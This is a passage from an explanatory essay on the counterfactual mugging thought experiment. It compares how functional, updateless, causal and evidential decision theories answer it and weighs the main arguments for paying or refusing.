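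But Nesov doesn't say how Omega makes its predictions. Suppose it has never examined her, and instead runs a separate program compiled from the same source code as hers. A physical change to her own rule wouldn't affect that program. Paying would cost her $100 on tails and gain her nothing on heads, so she would refuse, for the same reason that she defects against her twin. An FDT agent would still pay, because she takes both programs to depend on the same function. FDT's account of dependence therefore matters only for some versions of Omega, but an agent who updates on tails refuses to pay any of them.

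Updateless EDT pays in both versions, and it needs only statistics about how agents with various decision rules fare. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. They also warn that FDT and UDT are hard to compare because neither has a formal definition. Dai intended UDT to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues prefer to interpret it as using the same logical kind of dependence as FDT. If their interpretation is right, FDT and UDT agree on the mugging because they are nearly the same theory.

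### How early the prior has to be

An updateless agent needs a prior from before her observations, but it isn't obvious how long before them. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) approach this question in *Embedded Agency* through a card game they consider equivalent to the mugging. Alice draws a card, equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability, p, that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by being accurate, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

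Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 and she always loses 25 cents. A UDT agent therefore hides her low card, even though showing it would save her 25 cents this time, because never showing her card loses less on average.

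Demski and Garrabrant point out that following UDT makes sense only if your earlier self could foresee every situation you might face. Alice can do this because there are only two cards. A real agent is much smaller than the world she lives in, and sometimes has to consider possibilities that had never occurred to her, so her earlier self can't have had a view on how to respond to them.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests understanding such recommendations as cooperation with your past self, which it separates from decision theory proper. That past self's beliefs could serve as the prior, which would settle how early it should be. But in Nesov's story you never considered Omega's offer before the toss, so you would have to cooperate with a plan your past self never made.

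Not updating may not be enough to make an agent pay if Omega uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose it uses a distant digit of π that you have never calculated. If the digit is odd, Omega asks you for $100. If the digit is even, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid had the digit been odd. If your prior gives each possibility a probability of one half, paying is worth $4,950, as before. But Demski and Garrabrant note that a standard probability distribution gives every logical truth a probability of 1. If the digit is in fact odd, such a prior gives "even" a probability of 0, so paying is worth −$100 even though you haven't updated on anything.

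Paying in this version requires a prior that is uncertain about mathematics, and you have to decide how uncertain it should be. Suppose Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000 if 6288 + 1048 had been odd, but the sum is even, so it asks you for $100. Hardly anyone would pay, but an agent would if her prior came from before she had learned any arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares say an FDT agent's P should include a variable for this sum, "hopefully" with most of its probability on 7336. An FDT agent refuses if her P gives odd answers a total probability below 1/101.

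Her P must therefore already contain some mathematical knowledge, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how much. Dai also left this open, using an unspecified "mathematical intuition" as a placeholder in his algorithm. Demski and Garrabrant call this the problem of logical updatelessness and list it among the major open problems in decision theory.

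## The arguments for paying and for refusing

FDT recommends paying Omega, but that doesn't settle whether you should pay, because someone who finds the recommendation absurd can treat it as a reason to reject FDT.

### The case for refusing

The coin has landed tails. Omega will never give you anything, and Nesov stipulates that nothing else in the world depends on what you do, so your choice determines only whether you keep your $100. CDT and EDT disagree about Newcomb's problem, but both recommend keeping the money here.

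A refuser can agree with everything the payer says about heads, including that Omega would have given her nothing and that this would have been unfortunate. She only denies that this affects what she should do now.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) proposes a principle that supports refusing, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain what situation you are in and what each option would bring, you should choose the option that brings the most. On tails you are certain of both, and keeping $100 is better than losing it. MacAskill doesn't discuss the mugging, but a theory that recommends paying clearly violates his principle.

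This problem is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares because they want to judge decision theories by how well the agents who follow them do. Among the people Omega actually asks for money, those who refuse always end up $100 richer than those who pay. Nesov saw the difficulty and ends *Counterfactual Mugging* by asking whether giving up $100 for a merely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning.

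### Precommitment

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for taking one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see the $1 million before she chooses. They address readers who think it silly to leave a visible $1,000 behind, so one might expect the same arguments to support paying Omega in counterfactual mugging.

One argument is that if it is rational to bind yourself to do something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. With advance notice, followers of both CDT and EDT would bind themselves to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares add that following the correct theory should be rational by that theory's own standard, whereas by CDT's standard an agent should stop following CDT in future dilemmas.

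The premise holds for the mugging, since before the toss anyone would want to bind herself to pay. It is less clear that someone who hasn't bound herself should act as though she had. In the transparent-box problem, someone who does so usually finds a million dollars in front of her, but in the mugging, someone who does so after tails loses $100. The reason for binding herself was an even chance of $10,000, which she no longer has. Similarly, homeowners have good reason to buy fire insurance in January, but an uninsured homeowner whose house is still standing in December doesn't send an insurer the year's premium.

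The payer can reply that this insurer would have covered exactly the people who would send the premium in December. That is true, and it explains why you would want to be such a person in January. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that it can be rational to bind yourself to an act that will be irrational when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that the best theory endorses, so part of the dispute is about how to use the word. But the refuser knew all along that the coin might land tails and had a view about what she should do if it did, so she still has to explain why she dropped that view when it happened.

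She could also point out that in Nesov's story she never had a view, because she hadn't heard of Omega. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory has an answer to this. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes it as the view that you should follow the plan you would have committed yourself to when your life began, before anybody had predicted anything about you. That plan presumably includes paying Omega, unless your earliest beliefs made No-mega, the being who rewards refusers, too likely. Meacham's theory reaches this result without subjunctive dependence, but it requires you to care about what you would have wanted as a baby if you had been able to think about such plans, which is implausible.

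### The value of information

According to a common principle in economics, a rational agent should never expect free information to leave it worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the transparent box was full.

Suppose an EDT agent knows the rules and has to say, before she hears how the coin landed, whether she will give Omega $100 if it was tails. Omega's prediction is about this answer. Saying yes would mean that Omega had very probably predicted a yes, so she expects $4,950 from agreeing and nothing from declining, and she agrees.

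Now suppose she will hear the result before she decides. She and Omega both know that she will refuse on tails, so she gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. Learning the result costs her $4,950 in expectation, and she would pay any smaller sum for Omega not to tell her.

This is a problem for EDT but not for CDT. If Omega has already made its prediction, a CDT agent declines in both cases, because her answer can't affect the prediction and agreeing would cost her $50 on average. She does badly, but not because of the information. So the argument gives a refuser who follows CDT no reason to pay.

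Even a follower of EDT has a reply. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent pays. In their view, she does so to protect herself against a later choice that she can already see will be bad, and they find this less troubling than a case in which an EDT agent pays merely to avoid bad news. If they are right, hearing about the coin is a problem because it gives the agent's later self a chance to depart from the earlier plan. The argument from precommitment did not settle whether she should stick to that plan.

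### Utility

Yudkowsky and Soares think the other two arguments get their force from the one from utility. Followers of FDT get rich because they almost always see a full box, while followers of CDT and EDT almost always see an empty one.

If Omega plays its game with 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, and half of each group get heads, the payers collect $5,000,000 on heads and lose $50,000 on tails, an average gain of $4,950 each. The refusers get nothing. Payers therefore do much better averaged over both sides of the coin, but among the people who got tails, the 500 payers have lost $100 each and the 500 refusers have lost nothing.

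One can make the same comparison with the transparent boxes, but it is less persuasive there. Of 1,000 people disposed to take both boxes, only about ten will see a full one and do better than the one-boxers who see the same thing. In counterfactual mugging, half of all refusers see tails and come out ahead of the payers who also see tails.

Schwarz insists on this way of counting in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. In a comment under the post, he says a somewhat better test is how well a theory's followers do in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. The refuser does better on that test, because being asked for $100 after tails is one such problem. Schwarz admits he can't prove that this is the right test.

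Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to parental feeling, saying that everybody would be delighted to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on what the parent knows. If he knew what was in the boxes and his daughter didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT. The same reply applies to counterfactual mugging. A father who doesn't know how his daughter's coin landed should hope that she would pay if it landed tails, but once he hears that it did, he should hope that she keeps her money.

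Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's critique, tries to define the standard. He says an updateless agent "gets the most utility" in the sense that her policy has the highest expected value according to her prior. MacAskill had already seen a draft of this suggestion and objected with an example about sandwiches. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado to hummus, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. Your prior favours avocado, but you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the best policy according to the prior is to eat whichever you turn out to like, which is correct. But in this example the best policy and the best act after updating are the same, so it doesn't help us decide which to follow when they differ. Demski's standard is precise and the payer meets it, but a refuser has no reason to accept it unless she already thinks the prior should govern her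 choice.

### Fairness and No-mega

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They need a restriction like this. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT, and a reply to it points out that one can invent a similar persecution for the followers of any theory.

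The mugging isn't unfair in that way, since Omega doesn't care which decision theory you follow. But Yudkowsky and Soares also think it unfair for one problem to punish an agent for behaving rationally in a different problem. If the coin lands heads, Omega withholds $10,000 because you would have refused to pay on tails. Whether this is unfair in the second sense depends on whether heads and tails count as different problems.

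FDT's record in fair problems survives the mugging only if the coin toss and both its outcomes count as a single problem. The mugging is then fair, and FDT beats CDT by an expected $4,950. If the problem is just the request after tails, it is still fair, because you lose $100 if and only if you pay, but FDT does $100 worse than CDT. Omega punishes people for what they would do in a different problem only if heads counts as a separate problem.

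Yudkowsky and Soares do seem to count the different branches of a case as one problem. They treat the transparent boxes this way, although someone looking at an empty box is there because of what she would have done on seeing a full one. In the version that Schwarz refereed, they described fair problems in terms of the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior", which would include counterfactual mugging. Schwarz thought that this notion of fairness was tailored to FDT. He pointed out that causal decision theorists will say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no formal definition of fairness, so it is hard to see how they could answer him.

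No-mega illustrates the difficulty. It asks you for nothing and pays $10,000 only to those who would have refused Omega, so a CDT agent gets the money and an FDT agent gets nothing.

By Yudkowsky and Soares's standard this is unfair, because No-mega rewards conduct in somebody else's game. Yet Omega does something similar on heads. It also asks for nothing, and it decides whether to pay you by working out what you would have done in a situation that didn't arise. One difference is that Omega's request was one of the two possible results of the toss, whereas you may never have had any chance of meeting Omega before No-mega turned up. And if No-mega's offer is part of a game that the FDT agent knows about, she takes it into account, and refuses Omega if No-mega is likely enough. No-mega can exploit her only by judging her on how she would have played a game without No-mega in it. This seems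 a good enough reason to treat the two beings differently, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the game is over once the coin has landed.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

The strongest argument for refusing is that the refuser is richer in the actual world. Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called Cousin_it independently devised a game in which the refuser does not have this advantage, and Leong restates it in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Omega tosses a coin and asks you for $100 whichever way it lands. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

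| | Omega predicts that you would have paid on the other side | Omega predicts that you would have refused on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| You pay | $9,900 | −$100 |
| You refuse | $10,000 | $0 |

Whatever Omega predicts you would do if the coin had landed the other way, you are $100 better off refusing. But someone who always pays gets $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. As in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players who each do what is better for themselves end up worse off than two who don't, except that here the players are you if the coin lands heads and you if it lands tails.

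The game is a problem for anyone who thinks you should completely ignore possibilities you have ruled out. It gives weaker support for paying in Nesov's original game, because here you can have an ordinary selfish reason to pay. Heads and tails are mere labels, so you will probably respond to both in the same way. If you pay now, you would probably also have paid had the coin landed the other way, in which case Omega will have predicted this and you will get $10,000 in the actual world. The same reasoning leads people to cooperate with a twin. Someone who accepts FDT's account of dependence but updates on the coin can pay here and still refuse in Nesov's game, where she has nothing to gain by paying.

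The link between an agent's two responses is weaker if the game is lopsided, with Omega asking for $100 on heads but $200 on tails. The agent can then no longer assume that she would respond to both requests in the same way. An FDT agent pays both times without that assumption. She reckons that paying on tails would cost her $200 on tails and win her $10,000 on heads, for an average gain of $4,900, and similar reasoning leads her to pay on heads. She ends up with $9,900 on heads or $9,800 on tails. An updating agent who sees no link between her two responses refuses both times and gets nothing.

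In this case, updating leaves the agent worse off however the coin lands. That supports choosing by the prior as a general rule, and the rule implies that you should pay in the mugging. But everyone who follows the rule in this case gets paid, so a refuser can reasonably ask for an exception when following it gets her nothing.

Leong later proposed a version with higher stakes, because the original hadn't explained the point as well as he had hoped. If the coin lands one way, Omega asks you for $1. If it lands the other way, Omega does $1,000,000 worth of damage to you if it predicts that you would have refused to pay. One commenter objected that his other self doesn't exist, so nobody will be punished. Another replied that Omega's prediction about him is real, that he had just announced what it would be, and that the damage would follow. A third pointed out that the new version is a threat,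 whereas the old one was a bribe, and that one might refuse threats to discourage them. Leong answered by stipulating that nobody will ever know and that Omega will never do it again.

### A dollar for a blackmailer, and a bomb

The two best-known critics of FDT argue from other examples. In Schwarz's example, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you, and you can buy a blackmailer's permanent silence for $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. FDT may recommend refusing, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and it is too late to choose not to be.

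His report doesn't mention the mugging, but the objection carries over, since it is too late to choose the $10,000 once the coin has landed tails. The objection gains some force here, because a disposition to refuse blackmail keeps most blackmailers away, whereas no disposition can affect how Omega's coin lands. It also loses some, because the payer loses only $100, while someone who refuses blackmail risks ruin.

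A commenter replied in 2022 that Schwarz had overlooked how FDT handles fallible blackmailers. An FDT agent pays if the demand is small enough. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and that the blackmailer always targets people who would pay. The agent then refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. Schwarz correctly answered that the agent still refuses in some cases.

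A more interesting reply on LessWrong was that you can't be sure you are the real victim. You might be a hypothetical version of yourself in the blackmailer's calculations, in which case refusing will save the real you. Schwarz said he was quite sure he was real. If he is wrong, the same reasoning could also support paying in the mugging. Suppose that Omega makes its prediction on heads by running a conscious simulation of you, which believes that the coin landed tails. When you hear Omega's request, you may be that simulation, and paying would then win the real you $10,000. A 1% chance of being the simulation would be enough to make paying worthwhile, even for someone who updates on everything she sees. But this argument works only if Omega predicts people by simulating them in such detail and the simulation cares about the original's bank balance, neither of which Nesov's story requires.

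In MacAskill's example, Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and her note says that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so your reputation doesn't matter. FDT recommends taking Left, since an agent who takes Left almost certainly never faces a bomb and saves $100.

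MacAskill uses Bomb to show that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, which makes the case relevant to the mugging. In Bomb, someone disposed to take Left will almost never see the bomb, but if she does, she burns to death. In the mugging, someone disposed to pay Omega loses only $100, but she loses it half the time. Before the predictor made its prediction, planning to take Left would have been better unless you thought burning to death was worse than losing 10^26 dollars. It is easier to believe that this was a good plan than that you should still take Left after seeing the bomb.

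Demski replies that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how agents come to be in it. The description of Bomb implies that things would usually have gone differently, so we may judge a choice by how it does across all the possibilities. Another commenter finds MacAskill's story ambiguous. If the predictor's simulation of you saw no bomb, it would have taken Left, so the bomb in front of you proves that the predictor made a mistake. In that case, an updateless agent should take Right.

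The mugging leaves no such way out, because Nesov specifies both what Omega predicts and how you came to be asked. This makes it a cleaner test of Demski's principle than Bomb, and by that principle you should pay. According to *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, the argument over Bomb is stuck, with each side holding on to its intuitions. The mugging provokes milder intuitions, but the underlying disagreement is the same.

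MacAskill suggests a compromise: use CDT to assess both acts and what sort of person to be, and accept that the answers may differ. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. In counterfactual mugging, this would mean that you should make yourself a payer before the toss if you can, but that paying on tails is still a mistake. The position is attractive, and it explains why both answers sound sensible. An FDT agent would object that it gives her the wrong advice at the only moment when she has a decision to make, but a refuser would make the same objection to FDT.

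Recent academic papers on FDT have concentrated on other problems. Isaacs and Levinstein defend FDT against the charge that it recommends managing the news, an old complaint against EDT. They expect causal decision theorists to object to FDT's verdicts and counterfactuals instead. Paying Omega is open to both of these objections. It does not count as managing the news, because once the coin has landed tails, learning that you paid is bad news.

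*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT and calls FDT an interesting alternative. It argues that a viable theory should work for actual problems with no fantastic elements, and it favors discussing a gene-like lesion that affects people's decisions rather than Newcomb's predictor. Someone who refuses to pay might welcome this standard because Omega is hypothetical, but the game needs only a coin and someone who can predict you slightly better than chance. One of Nesov's first readers proposed trying it on some friends. However, you may have other reasons to pay a friend, as with Bob and his lottery ticket.
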